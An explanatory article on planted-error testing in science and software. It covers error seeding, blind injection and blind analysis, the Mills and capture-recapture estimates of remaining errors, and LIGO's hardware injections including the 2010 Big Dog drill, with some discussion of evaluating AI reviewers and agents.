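# Planted errors as a test of scientific analysis pipelines and AI agents

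## What is a planted-error test, and what can be planted?

In a planted-error test, a tester deliberately puts something false into a scientific analysis and checks whether any person or software reacts to it. The tester might add a fake signal to a detector's data, shift a calibration constant, break a line of code or change a number in a finished paper. Because the tester knows what was planted and where, they can score the response against a known answer. Physicists and software engineers have used such tests for decades. Researchers now also use them on AI agents, which are language models that use tools, such as a code interpreter, to carry out multi-step tasks.

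### Why a plausible number is not enough

Most scientific results come from a pipeline, a chain of mostly software steps that turns raw data into a result. Pipelines are hard to check because in research nobody knows the right answer beforehand. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any reliable way to judge whether an output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, uses a function that identifies leap years as its easy case, because everyone knows which years are leap years and so anyone can test it. For most real programs, the answers are not available in advance, and working them out by hand is laborious.

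A faulty pipeline can run normally and still produce wrong output. *Testing Scientific Software* (Kanewala and Bieman, 2018), a review of 62 studies, describes subtle faults of this kind. In one case, several programs written for geoscientists gave reasonable but essentially different results. In others, scientists thought they had to change their physics model, but later traced the problem to small faults in the code. *Plausible but Wrong* (2026), a case study of AI agents doing astrophysics, likewise warns of silent numerical errors that the final output may not reveal.

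Without an answer key, a tester can still partly check a pipeline by asserting a condition that any correct output must meet (a mass is positive), comparing two related runs (doubling every reading should double the average), or running two programs that should agree. A wrong answer can pass all of these checks. A pipeline with the wrong calibration constant still gives a positive mass, still doubles the average when the readings double, and still agrees with a second program that reads the same constant.

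Planting an error gives the tester a case with a known answer. In *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, Abram (2026) points out that an AI system can look up the answer to a solved problem, while nobody can grade its answer to an unsolved one. One of Abram's solutions is to treat a published article as correct and introduce an error into it. The change must actually be an error, and Abram notes that when a second AI agent writes the subtle errors, someone has to verify that each is a mistake and not an acceptable variation.

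### Four things to plant

For example, a laboratory weighs a metal block five times on a balance and gets readings of 200, 202, 198, 201 and 199 counts. The pipeline multiplies each reading by a calibration constant of 0.50 grams per count, which gives 100, 101, 99, 100.5 and 99.5 grams. The laboratory expects the block to weigh 100 grams, so the pipeline drops any reading that differs from that by 2 grams or more, assuming it is a mistake. It then averages the rest. Here it keeps all five readings and reports 100.0 ± 0.35 grams, where the uncertainty is the standard deviation of the readings divided by the square root of their number.

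The tester can first plant a signal, a fake effect of known size. Adding 4 counts to every raw reading imitates a block 2 grams heavier, so the pipeline should return 102.0. It returns 101.25, because the rule about slips now throws out three of the five readings. More than a third of the signal is lost, and there was no sign in the original run that this could happen.

Suppose the laboratory removes the rule. The pipeline now reports 102.0 grams for the planted signal, and the tester next plants a systematic error, which pushes results the same way each time and does not average out with more data. Changing the calibration constant from 0.50 to 0.51 raises every reading by 2 percent, so the pipeline reports 102.0 ± 0.36 grams for a block that weighs 100. More weighings would shrink the stated uncertainty but not the 2-gram error. The planted signal gave the same average, so telling a heavier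 block from a wrong constant takes outside information, such as a reference weight stamped 50 grams that the pipeline measures as 51.

A bug in the code is the third possibility. If the loop stops one reading early, the pipeline averages only the first four values and reports 100.1 ± 0.43, which nobody would question. If it adds up four values and still divides by five, it reports 80.1, and anyone who knows roughly what the block weighs will object. The two bugs are near neighbours in the code and very far apart in difficulty. (Mutation testing, a standard method in software engineering, makes small code changes of this sort automatically.)

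Finally, the tester can leave the data and code unchanged and plant a false statement in the report, such as an uncertainty of 0.035 grams instead of 0.35 grams. Rerunning the pipeline will not reveal this error unless someone compares the output with the report.

Whatever the tester plants, the test also needs a clean control, an item with nothing planted in it. Otherwise a reviewer who objects to everything gets full marks. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) had AI reviewers read four versions of each of 30 papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. One version was clean, and the other three each contained four planted errors, one of each type: general issues, mathematics, numerics and citations. Putting all twelve errors into a single copy would have required fewer reviews, but the study spread them out to keep the density of errors closer to that of a typical real paper.

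### Pipeline, checker or agent

The same planted fault can test quite different things, and a pass means something different for each.

When the pipeline is under test, it passes if it returns the planted value within its stated uncertainty. Passing is evidence that the steps the signal went through handle this kind of signal correctly at this size. It is weaker evidence that the whole result is correct, because in real data the tester knows only the part they added. For example, if the tester adds 4 counts to every reading from the balance with the bad constant of 0.51, the average rises by 2.04 grams instead of the expected 2.00. The pipeline passes because this discrepancy is far smaller than the stated uncertainty of 0.36 grams, but its figure for the block is still 2 grams too high.

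A checker is anything meant to catch errors, such as a test suite, a human reviewer or an AI reviewer. When a planted-error test targets a checker, the analysis containing the error is not itself being tested, and the checker passes if it flags the corrupted item but not the clean one. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), for instance, planted 36 errors in a paper that an AI agent had written and gave every participant the same corrupted paper and code. One group could consult an AI audit agent and another had to work without AI tools, so the comparison measured what the audit agent added to the reviewers' own checking.

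The checker's objection should also identify the planted error. If a checker rejects code because of its formatting, it hasn't found an indexing error planted in that code. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) planted defects in AI-written scientific code and used a language model to judge whether the stated reason for each rejection named the planted defect.

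The third candidate is the agent that does the analysis. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in particle physics, lets an agent develop an analysis pipeline on a public set of simulated data. The testers then freeze the finished pipeline and run it on many "sealed worlds", simulated datasets with planted truths that the agent has not seen. This works like a pipeline test, but the score reflects the agent's work because the agent chose how to do the analysis. One could also give an agent a corrupted calibration file and see whether it reports the fault before it commits to a result. An agent might well pass the first kind of test and fail the second if it builds a sound analysis but uses the corrupted file without questioning it.

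### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

A checker's results fit in a two-by-two table. Suppose a reviewer reads 40 clean copies of the balance report and 20 corrupted copies, each with one planted error. Suppose also that every objection to a corrupted copy names the planted error.

| | Reviewer objects | Reviewer does not object |
|---|---|---|
| Error planted | 16 (hits) | 4 (misses) |
| Nothing planted | 8 (false alarms) | 32 (correct passes) |

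The detection rate, or recall, is the share of planted errors that the checker finds (hits divided by hits plus misses). Here it is 16 out of 20, or 80 percent. The false-alarm rate is how often the checker objects wrongly, and studies calculate it in two legitimate ways. Eight false alarms are 20 percent of the 40 clean copies but 33 percent of all 24 objections, so a false-alarm rate is hard to interpret unless the study states which total it used.

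The bottom row is also weak because "clean" means only that the tester planted nothing, and a published paper may well contain natural errors, which nobody planted. Abram lists four possible outcomes: the system finds the planted error, finds a natural error, flags a correct step, or misses the planted error. Only the last two are failures, but automatic scoring can reliably recognise only the first and the last, so it will count finding a natural error as a false alarm. Unless somebody reads the system's objections, the measured false-alarm rate is best taken as an upper limit.

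### Blind injection and blind analysis

Many of these tests use a blind injection, which is a planted signal or error whose existence the tester hides from those under test until they have committed to an answer. Physicists who search for gravitational waves have tested themselves this way. The term can be confused with blind analysis, an older practice in which the true result is hidden.

Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* defines a blind analysis as a measurement made without looking at the answer. Blinding aims to prevent experimenter's bias, the unintended shift of a result towards earlier results or theoretical expectations. The paper's early example is Dunnington's measurement of the electron's charge-to-mass ratio, published in 1933. The result depended on the angle between the electron source and the detector. Dunnington asked the machinist to pick an arbitrary angle near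 340 degrees, and measured it accurately only after completing the rest of the analysis. The KTeV experiment later applied the same idea in software. Its fitting program added a secret constant to the result and, at random, flipped the result's sign, so the physicists could not tell even which way the answer moved as they changed the analysis.

In the laboratory with the balance, a colleague could add a secret 37.2 grams to the printed average. The others would see 137.2 and could debate which readings to keep without knowing which choice brought the block closer to 100. This guards against choosing readings to get a desired answer, but it would not correct the original rule that dropped readings far from 100, because that rule works the same whether or not anyone can see the average. A planted signal would expose the rule at once, but it would not stop anyone from keeping only the readings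 that give the answer they want.

*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) applies the blind-analysis rule to AI agents, which should tune an analysis only on simulated samples and use the observed data only in the final statistical test. The concern is that an agent can produce a result that looks statistically valid but rests on wrong physics.

The two practices overlap in "salting", which *Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* (Baxter, Bloch and colleagues, 2021) lists among the ways to control bias. Experimenters mix fake signal events into the data and keep their number and identity secret until the analysis is final. Unlike a mask over the whole signal region, salting lets analysts look at every event and so discover rare backgrounds early. However, believable fakes are hard to make. In *Search for Low-Mass Dark Matter with CDMSlite Using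 a Profile Likelihood Fit* (2018), the experimenters replaced a secret number of events, between 280 and 840, with artificial ones. They restored the original events at the last step, before running the final fits. The fakes hid the true amount of signal. They would also have served as a blind injection if the experimenters had scored how many of them the analysis recovered.

### From radar crews to programmers

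The usual account traces planted errors in software back to air defence. In the early 1950s the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, began studying how radar crews behave under heavy workloads. SDC, the organisation that grew out of this work, included a 1956 history of it in a collection of papers, *Some Documents of Historical Interest*. RAND's equipment read spots off 70-millimetre film and turned them into blips on a station's real radar scopes. A station at Boron, California, was the first to get the training programme, in August 1954. RAND then planned similar training for SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a computerised air-defence network. *SAGE System*, a programming document, describes simulated radar inputs for training missions and a simulation system that was a permanent part of the SAGE software.

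Gerald Weinberg brought the idea to programming in *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (first published in 1971 according to *RISE* (2012), a review of the book, though some accounts say 1970). His model was a radar operator who watches a screen for eight hours at a stretch, looking for something that almost never appears. Artificial events kept such operators alert, and because the system controlled the events, it could also measure each operator's performance. Weinberg proposed "bebugging" to train and evaluate programmers in the same way. A system would introduce random errors into a program, record them and hide them from the person testing it. He thought programmers were overconfident and expected them to search harder once they knew that the program contained errors they had not put there themselves. He conceded that a fake bug can't be made as convincing as a fake aircraft on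 a radar screen.

The emphasis later moved from the programmer to the program. Weinberg's *The Art of Bugging* (2015), a humorous list, first published in 1981, of the ways bugs get into software, defines be-bugging as a way to measure debugging. The percentage of planted bugs that testers find gives an estimate of how many unplanted ones might remain.

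## How does a detection rate become an estimate of the errors that remain?

The arithmetic for such an estimate is usually named after Harlan Mills. Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, traces it to a technical report that Mills wrote at IBM in 1972.

### The Mills estimate

A tester plants S errors in a program and hands it to a reviewer, who finds s of them. The reviewer also finds n natural errors. Nobody knows N, the total number of natural errors, but if the reviewer finds both kinds at the same rate, then n/N = s/S, and so

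N = nS/s.

Suppose the laboratory with the balance now has a few thousand lines of analysis code. The tester plants 20 errors in it, and the reviewer finds 16 of those and 40 natural ones. The estimate is 40 × 20 / 16 = 50 natural errors in all, of which 10 remain. Somebody has to check that the 40 are real, because if 8 are false alarms, the estimate drops to 32 × 20 / 16 = 40.

With only 20 planted errors, the measured detection rate depends partly on luck. An exact 95 percent binomial interval on 16 out of 20 runs from 56 to 94 percent. If the true detection rate were 56 percent, a reviewer would find 16 or more only one time in forty, and if it were 94 percent, finding 16 or fewer would be equally rare. Dividing the 40 natural finds by each limit gives a total of 42 to 71 natural errors, so an estimated 2 to 31 remain. This range is a little too narrow because it ignores the effect of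 luck on the 40 natural finds. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, showed how to get correct limits from the full test results.

### When natural errors are harder to find

The estimate depends on planted and natural errors being equally easy to find. If the reviewer finds 80 percent of planted errors but only 40 percent of natural ones, then finding 40 natural errors implies a total of 100, so 60 remain instead of the estimated 10.

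In both cases the reviewer finds 16 of the 20 planted errors and 40 others, so the tester can't tell from those counts which case is true. The binomial interval doesn't help, because it accounts only for luck, and 60 remaining errors is nearly twice its upper limit of 31. There is some reason to expect the estimate to be too low. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, by Briand, El Emam and colleagues, cites an objection by the reliability researcher John Musa and co-authors that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones.

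Pfleeger points out that nobody knows what the natural errors look like before finding them, which makes it hard to plant errors that resemble them. Pfleeger suggests copying faults from the records of similar past projects, but this helps only if such projects exist and really are similar.

Another partial remedy is to sort errors by difficulty. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, includes models that do this, which require that anyone who sees an error can assign it to the right category. Suppose 10 of the 20 planted errors were easy and 10 were hard, and the reviewer found all the easy ones and 6 of the hard ones. The reviewer also found 40 natural errors, 10 easy and 30 hard. The estimate is 10 easy natural errors plus 30 × 10 / 6 = 50 hard ones, or 60 in total. The reviewer found the same numbers as before, 16 of the 20 planted errors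 and 40 natural ones, but the estimate of remaining errors is now 20 instead of 10. Within each category, planted and natural errors still have to be equally easy to find.

The number of planted errors can also change the detection rate. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* spread its planted errors over several copies of each paper to keep their density realistic. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) measured the effect of density by planting between one and nine security flaws per file and asking language models to find them. In C code, Llama-3.3-70B found 94 percent of the flaws when there was one per file and 46 percent when there were nine. For the smaller Qwen2.5-32B, the rate fell from 70 to 15 percent. The models tended to stop after reporting a few flaws. This may lower detection of planted and natural errors in the same file equally, in which case the Mills ratio still holds. But a rate measured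 on a heavily seeded file would be far too low for a file with a single error.

*Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, calls the assumptions "troubling" and advises against placing much confidence in any estimate of remaining faults. But it says an estimate with known weaknesses is better than a guess, and suggests deriving several estimates in different ways.

### Two reviewers and no planting

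One of those other ways, capture-recapture, needs no planted errors. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. When two reviewers work separately, the errors that the first one finds correspond to the marked fish, and the errors that the second one finds correspond to the second catch.

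Pfleeger works through an example with two test groups. The first finds 25 faults and the second finds 30, with 15 in common. Since the first group found 15 of the second group's 30, its detection rate is about 50 percent. Its 25 faults are therefore about half of the total, so the estimated total is 50. The two groups have found 40 different faults between them, which leaves an estimated 10. This is the Mills estimate with the second group's finds in place of the planted errors. In general, if two reviewers find a and b errors and share m, the estimated total is ab/m, which statisticians call the Lincoln-Petersen estimate.

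The formula fails when the reviewers share no errors, because it then divides by zero, and with small numbers it gives too high a total on average. Chapman's correction deals with both problems:

N = (a + 1)(b + 1)/(m + 1) − 1.

For Pfleeger's groups it gives 49.4. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), which uses the method to count markets on a betting site, gives the standard formula for the variance: (a + 1)(b + 1)(a − m)(b − m), divided by (m + 1)²(m + 2). Here the variance is 27.8, so the standard error is 5.3 and the 95 percent interval runs from 39 to 60. The lower end is impossible because the groups have already found 40 faults, so the normal approximation is rough at this size.

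The correction does not remove the effect of chance on the overlap. In one example from the Air Force report, a program has 270 errors and each of two debuggers finds 60, so they should have about 13 in common. If they happen to have 9 in common, the corrected estimate is 371 errors, and if they have 19, it is 195.

A worse problem is that reviewers tend to find the same easy errors. Suppose a program has 50 easy errors and 50 hard ones, and two reviewers each find 80 percent of the easy ones and 20 percent of the hard ones, or 40 + 10 = 50 errors. If they work independently, both will find 64 percent of the easy errors (32) and 4 percent of the hard ones (2). The Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is then 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74. Together the reviewers have found 66 errors, so they would conclude that about 8 remain, when 34 do. Because they worked independently, the undercount comes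 entirely from the mixture of easy and hard errors.

Planted errors make it possible to check this, because the true total is known. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 AI-written pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. In one pair of reviews, a fresh session of the model that had written the material found 56 of them, GPT-5.4 found 64, and 35 were the same. Independent reviewers facing equally difficult errors would have shared about 24. Chapman's formula turns Song's counts into an estimate of 102 errors, with an interval from 89 to 115. The two models had found 85, so anyone relying on the overlap would expect about 17 more. In fact 65 remained. Unequal difficulty is a likely part of the explanation: over all its runs, the fresh session found 48 percent of the planted factual errors but only 13 percent of the places where the material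 failed to handle its context. (Song matched findings to errors automatically and did not check the matches by hand, so the individual counts are approximate.)

Software engineers had the same problem with human reviewers. Early users of the method on design reviews didn't know the true number of defects, so they could only ask the inspectors whether the estimate seemed plausible. Briand and colleagues used requirements documents with known defects that professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had inspected. One was a 17-page specification for a cash machine, with 29 defects. Using the inspectors' real results, they formed every possible team of two or more and compared each team's estimate with the known number. The estimates were usually too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough to use with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, the best versions allowed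 some defects to be harder to find than others, and their median error was between 5 and 16 percent.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that software reviews do not fully meet the assumptions of capture-recapture, so the method undercounts the remaining faults. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, report that most evaluations recommended a model in which some faults are harder to find than others.

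The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers look in different places. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes two automatic searches for citations, one by label and one by name. An author needs to cite a result in only one of these ways, so each search tends to miss what the other finds. The overlap is then too small, which makes the estimated total too large. Giving one reviewer a paper's code and the other its text could have the same effect.

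### What a perfect score proves

If the reviewer finds all 20 planted errors, the Mills estimate of the remaining natural errors is zero. The usual interval of plus or minus two standard errors is no use, because the standard error calculated from 20 out of 20 is also zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this kind of approximation for any AI test with fewer than a few hundred items.

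One can calculate the highest miss rate compatible with a perfect score. Let n now be the number of trials and q the true miss rate. If the trials are independent, the chance of no misses is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the upper 95 percent limit on q, which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

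*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, gives exact upper limits on the failure rate for small tests: 13.9 percent after 20 clean trials and 5.8 percent after 50. A reviewer that catches all 20 planted errors may therefore still miss about one error in seven. If that reviewer also found 40 natural errors, up to 6 more could remain, assuming planted and natural errors are equally easy to find. Stronger claims need far more trials. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, requires 29 clean trials to show a failure rate below 10 percent, 299 for 1 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if a model produces harmful output once in a thousand prompts, a test with 313 prompts has a 73 percent chance of finding none.

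Pfleeger gives a more optimistic formula for programs in which testers find all S planted errors and no natural ones. The confidence that the program is free of faults is S/(S + 1), or 91 percent for 10 planted errors and 98 percent for 49. The reasoning seems to be that a single natural error, if it were as easy to find as the 10 planted ones, would have a 1 in 11 chance of being found last, so the test would have a 91 percent chance of exposing it. Pfleeger describes this figure as the probability that the program has no faults, but that probability also depends on how likely faults were before the test.

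All these limits are valid only if the trials are independent, but testers often plant the same fault many times. Suppose the 20 planted errors are 4 faults planted 5 times each, such as a wrong calibration constant in five different files. A reviewer will probably catch all five or miss all five, depending on whether they know to check calibration constants. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that when the results within a group are perfectly correlated, the group counts as one observation. In that case there are only 4 trials, and the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 14 to 53 percent.

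When trials within a group are partly correlated, *GYROval* (2026) quotes a formula from survey sampling, the design effect 1 + ρ(k − 1), where k is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With k = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 20 trials provide about as much information as 7 independent ones, and the limit is roughly 36 percent. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a study of errors planted in manuscripts, accounts for this correlation by grouping its analysis by error, in 145 clusters. Running the same reviewer on the same error ten times shows how consistent the reviewer is, but provides little information about other errors.

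### Common errors and rare errors

Someone who receives a reviewer's objections wants to know how many of them are right, as well as how many errors the reviewer missed. The share that are right depends heavily on how common errors are.

In the earlier example, the reviewer of the balance report objected to 80 percent of the corrupted copies and 20 percent of the clean ones. Suppose this reviewer reads 1,000 reports, each with one error or none, and objects at the same rates.

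| Reports with an error | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Errors among the reports that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 31% | 20 of 740 (2.7%) |
| 10 | 8 | 198 | 4% | 2 of 794 (0.25%) |

When half the reports contain an error, 80 percent of the reviewer's alarms are true, but when only 1 percent do, just 4 percent of the same reviewer's alarms are true. For at least half the alarms to be true when 1 percent of reports contain an error, the reviewer could object to no more than about 0.8 percent of clean reports.

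The last column shows the opposite trend. When errors are rare, a report that passes is very likely to be sound, but it was already very likely to be sound before anyone read it. When errors are common, one in five reports that pass still contains an error.

In a planted-error test, the tester decides how common errors are, so the share of objections that are right in the test is a poor guide to the share in ordinary use. The original test had 20 corrupted copies and 40 clean ones, and two thirds of the objections were right. With 20 corrupted copies and 2,000 clean ones, about 4 percent of the same reviewer's objections would have been right. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate on clean items apply better to ordinary use, and anyone with a rough idea of how common natural errors are can use them to redo the table.

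### Detection by severity

A count of remaining errors doesn't measure how much harm they do. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) points out that developers releasing software need to know how people use it to get from the number of remaining faults to the chance that a user encounters one. In a scientific analysis, ten errors in a plotting routine that nobody runs matter less than one wrong constant.

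The average detection rate has a similar weakness. Suppose a tester plants errors of four sizes in the laboratory's code, with equal numbers of each. An error's size is how far it shifts the final result. Two reviewers each find half of the planted errors. The table also shows the natural errors in the code, which the tester cannot see.

| Shift in the result | Found by reviewer A | Found by reviewer B | Natural errors of this size |
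|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 50% | 35 |
| 1% | 20% | 50% | 10 |
| 10% | 80% | 50% | 5 |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 0 |

The second and third columns are detection curves, which give the detection rate at each level of severity. Reviewer A is better if only large errors matter, because B misses half of them. But most of the natural errors here are small. B finds 25 of the 50, and the Mills estimate is 50, which is correct. A finds only 6, two that shift the result by 1 percent and four that shift it by 10 percent. Because A's average detection rate is 50 percent, the Mills estimate from those 6 errors is 12.

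The curve allows a better estimate because the calculation can be done separately for each error size. Two errors found at a detection rate of 20 percent imply 10 errors, and four found at 80 percent imply 5, both of which are correct. The curve also shows, as the average does not, that A's detection rate is zero for the smallest errors, so there could be any number of them even though A found none.

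Equally severe errors can differ in how hard they are to detect, though. Anyone would notice the earlier bug that put the 100-gram block at 80.1 grams, but an error of the same size in the mass of an unfamiliar object might well go unnoticed. A tester who wants to use the curve for natural errors therefore has to plant errors that resemble them in kind as well as in size.

A curve also needs more planted errors than an average does. If 20 errors are spread evenly over four sizes, each point on the curve is based on five errors, and a reviewer who finds all five of one size could still miss up to 45 percent of errors that size.

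## What have scientists learned by planting signals in their own data?

Scientists who search for rare effects need to know how many they would miss. They cannot learn this from a search that finds nothing, so many of them plant signals in their own data. Some of the most elaborate tests were at LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, which looks for the ripples in space that Einstein predicted.

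### Pushing LIGO's mirrors

LIGO has two detectors, in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana. Each sends laser light along two 4-kilometre arms, between mirrors that hang like pendulums. A passing gravitational wave makes one arm slightly longer than the other. The first generation of detectors could sense movements of about a ten-thousandth of a proton's diameter.

A hardware injection imitates a gravitational wave by pushing a mirror. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes the method LIGO has used since December 2015. A computer calculates the signal a wave would produce and converts it into a varying brightness for a second laser, allowing for the way the mirror swings. The pressure of two beams from this laser moves the mirror at the end of one arm. The control system then adjusts the other arm to keep the average arm length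 constant, so the two arms differ as they would in a real wave. A sensor measures the reflected light to record what the laser actually did. The fake signal then goes through the same electronics, calibration, noise removal and search software as a real one.

In a software injection, physicists add the fake signal to the data after recording it. This takes little effort and leaves the detector undisturbed, so they can plant many signals and measure the detection rate for sources of different masses and distances. But a software injection assumes that the detector responds to a wave as the physicists think it does. Hardware injections test that assumption. Brown's *Testing the LIGO Inspiral Analysis with Hardware Injections* describes an early trial in September 2002, in which the pipeline recovered the time of each signal to within 1/4096 of a second and its distance to within the calibration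 uncertainty of about 30 percent.

After each of its first two confirmed detections, LIGO injected ten similar signals. The search recovered most of them at the strength expected from software injections. One was too faint at Livingston to pass the search's threshold, which ordinary noise could explain. Another appeared weaker than expected because a burst of noise followed it. This close agreement gives physicists reason to trust the much larger set of software injections.

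LIGO also injects some signals continuously. A spinning neutron star that is slightly lopsided should emit a faint, steady wave, which nobody had detected by January 2026. Baxi, Leviton and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring of Continuous-Wave Hardware Injections in LIGO Interferometers*, report on 18 such stars that LIGO simulated during its fourth observing run, from May 2023 to November 2025. Six were strong enough to show up in a single day of data, so the team could quickly spot an accidental time delay or a flipped sign in the electronics. This check mattered most after the weekly maintenance on Tuesdays. Baxi and colleagues say the main benefit is checking the detector's response, including the calibration and the cleaning of the data. They say that comparing search programs would not by itself justify pushing the mirrors, because software injections into a copy of the data would be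 enough.

LIGO calibrates its output with the same kind of laser on the other arm, so an error in brightness that affected both lasers equally could cancel out and go undetected even in this end-to-end test. The earlier balance example had the same problem, where two programs agreed because both read the same wrong constant.

### Channels that must not respond

Besides the main signal, LIGO records thousands of auxiliary channels, from seismometers and microphones to the detector's own control signals. When one of these channels shows a disturbance, researchers can exclude, or veto, the data from that moment. But if the channel also responds to gravitational waves, a strong wave would trigger a veto of the data containing it.

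Loud hardware injections expose such channels. In Advanced LIGO's first observing run, the team made three sets of 12 injections, all with a signal-to-noise ratio above 100. For each auxiliary channel, they counted the disturbances within a tenth of a second of an injection and compared the count with the number expected by chance. Biwer and colleagues found that only channels with an obvious connection to the arm lengths responded. The test has since become routine. Glanzer, Helmling-Cornell and colleagues (2026), in *LIGO Detector Characterization*, describe its use on about 5,000 channels in the fourth run. *Virgo Detector Characterization and Data Quality during the O3 run* (2022) reports that 69 of about 2,500 channels at Virgo, the detector in Italy that works with LIGO, were unsafe for vetoes.

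A channel that passes the safety test could still respond to a signal at a frequency the team did not inject. Even a safe channel can veto a real signal by coincidence, as happened in one of LIGO's early blind injections.

### The Big Dog

In LIGO's blind injections, a small team pushed the mirrors without telling the analysts when, or whether, it had done so. In 2010, LIGO reported two of these injections from its fifth science run, which ended in 2007. One imitated the signal from two objects of 1.1 and 5.1 solar masses spiralling together. Earthquakes near Sumatra were shaking the ground at the Livingston detector at the time, so a seismic veto rejected the signal. The physicists investigated it anyway and concluded that the shaking did little to weaken the case for it, according to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010).

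The other planted signal imitated a short burst. In *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts*, Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2010) found it with one of their three search programs and estimated that noise would produce something similar once every 43 years. They had searched the equivalent of 5.1 years of data, so the chance of noise producing at least one such event was roughly 10 percent. That was too high to claim a detection, so although the search had recovered the signal correctly, they neither confirmed the event nor ruled it out.

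*The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*, a *Nautilus* article by LIGO scientists Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein, describes the best-known blind injection, which came on 16 September 2010. A year earlier, the collaborations had agreed that about five people could secretly add fake signals to the data, without the knowledge of even much of the top management. The analysts knew only that there might be fakes. An alert woke Kanner at 2:40 a.m., and after half an hour on the phone, nine people in the United States and Italy decided to send robotic telescopes to look for the source. The physicists called it the Big Dog because it seemed to lie in the constellation Canis Major.

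They then had to work out how often noise could produce such an event. They shifted one detector's data in time by more than a wave needs to travel between the sites, so that any remaining coincidence had to be an accident. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) reports that the first 100 shifts showed only that the rate was below one in 23 years. The physicists then shifted four months of data by every multiple of five seconds, which gave them the equivalent of 200,000 years of noise. They found five accidental coincidences at least as loud as the event, or one in 40,000 years. Because they had searched six combinations of mass range and detectors, they divided by six and reported one in 7,000 years. All five coincidences paired the Big Dog's own signal at Hanford with noise at Livingston, so none remained when the physicists left out the eight seconds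 around the event.

They also looked for other explanations. A loud burst of noise had hit the Livingston detector nine seconds before the merger, but the signal lasted less than four seconds, so the two did not overlap. Seismometers, magnetometers and other sensors showed nothing that could account for the event, and the telescopes found no afterglow.

LIGO and Virgo scientists took a planted signal through the whole process of announcing a discovery. Hundreds of them argued over a paper, including whether its title should claim a detection or only evidence for one, and a separate committee checked the work. On 14 March 2011, about 300 people met in Arcadia, California, and another 100 joined by video. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves* reports that they voted unanimously that the evidence was sufficient. After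 they opened champagne, Jay Marx, the director of the LIGO Laboratory, opened an envelope and told them that the signal was fake.

The analysts got the time of the event right and matched the shape of the signal well. But they mistook it for a merger of two black holes instead of the intended black hole and neutron star, and the source was nowhere near Canis Major. Within hours they traced much of the problem to the injection software. It used an outdated model of the waves and had a sign error that distorted the comparison between detectors, which physicists use to locate a source. LIGO's account places this error in one detector, while *Parameter estimation for compact binary coalescence signals* (2013) places it at both LIGO sites, which would make them disagree with Virgo. The 2013 paper also describes a bug that set part of the signal to zero.

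Once the analysts allowed for the outdated model and the flipped sign, they recovered the intended masses of 24.8 and 1.7 times the Sun's. But they still got two black holes if they assumed that the objects did not spin, so the analysis also had a weakness. Anyone who had only checked the results against the envelope would have blamed the analysts for all of these discrepancies.

The Big Dog injection tested what people would do after the software found something, which thousands of software injections could not test. Kanner and Weinstein write that before 2011 it was unclear whether any amount of evidence would satisfy the whole collaboration. They also think the possibility of a fake restrained both the enthusiasts and the sceptics, though this is the judgement of two participants, not a measured effect. One successful injection provides almost no information about LIGO's detection rate.

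### After the first real detection

When LIGO detected its first real gravitational wave, on 14 September 2015, the physicists reused the 2010 checklist and also had to rule out another drill. A member of the earlier injection team said nobody had set up a team for the current engineering run, but the others still asked to inspect the secret channel, and found it empty. They also considered whether a disgruntled colleague had secretly injected the signal. That person would have had to push mirrors almost 2,000 miles apart in perfect coordination and erase the traces. A search of dozens of channels found no sign of this.

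Biwer and colleagues report that LIGO made no blind injections in that first observing run and planned none for later ones, probably because scientists could soon practice on real signals. By January 2025, LIGO and its partners had 390 significant candidates. According to *Open Data from LIGO, Virgo, and KAGRA* (2026), the only hardware injections in the LIGO data released from the second part of the fourth run are the simulated neutron stars, whose properties are public.

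One of the old fakes later looked like a real detection. Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026), in *GW070605*, ran modern software on LIGO's early data and found an apparent merger of two neutron stars on 5 June 2007. They estimated that noise would produce such a strong candidate less than once in a billion years. The original searches could not have found it because they required two detectors and only Livingston was running. No public or internal list included an injection at that time, but the channel that once carried blind injections to a mirror contained the same signal. Somebody had apparently cut the waveform off too early and never recorded the test.

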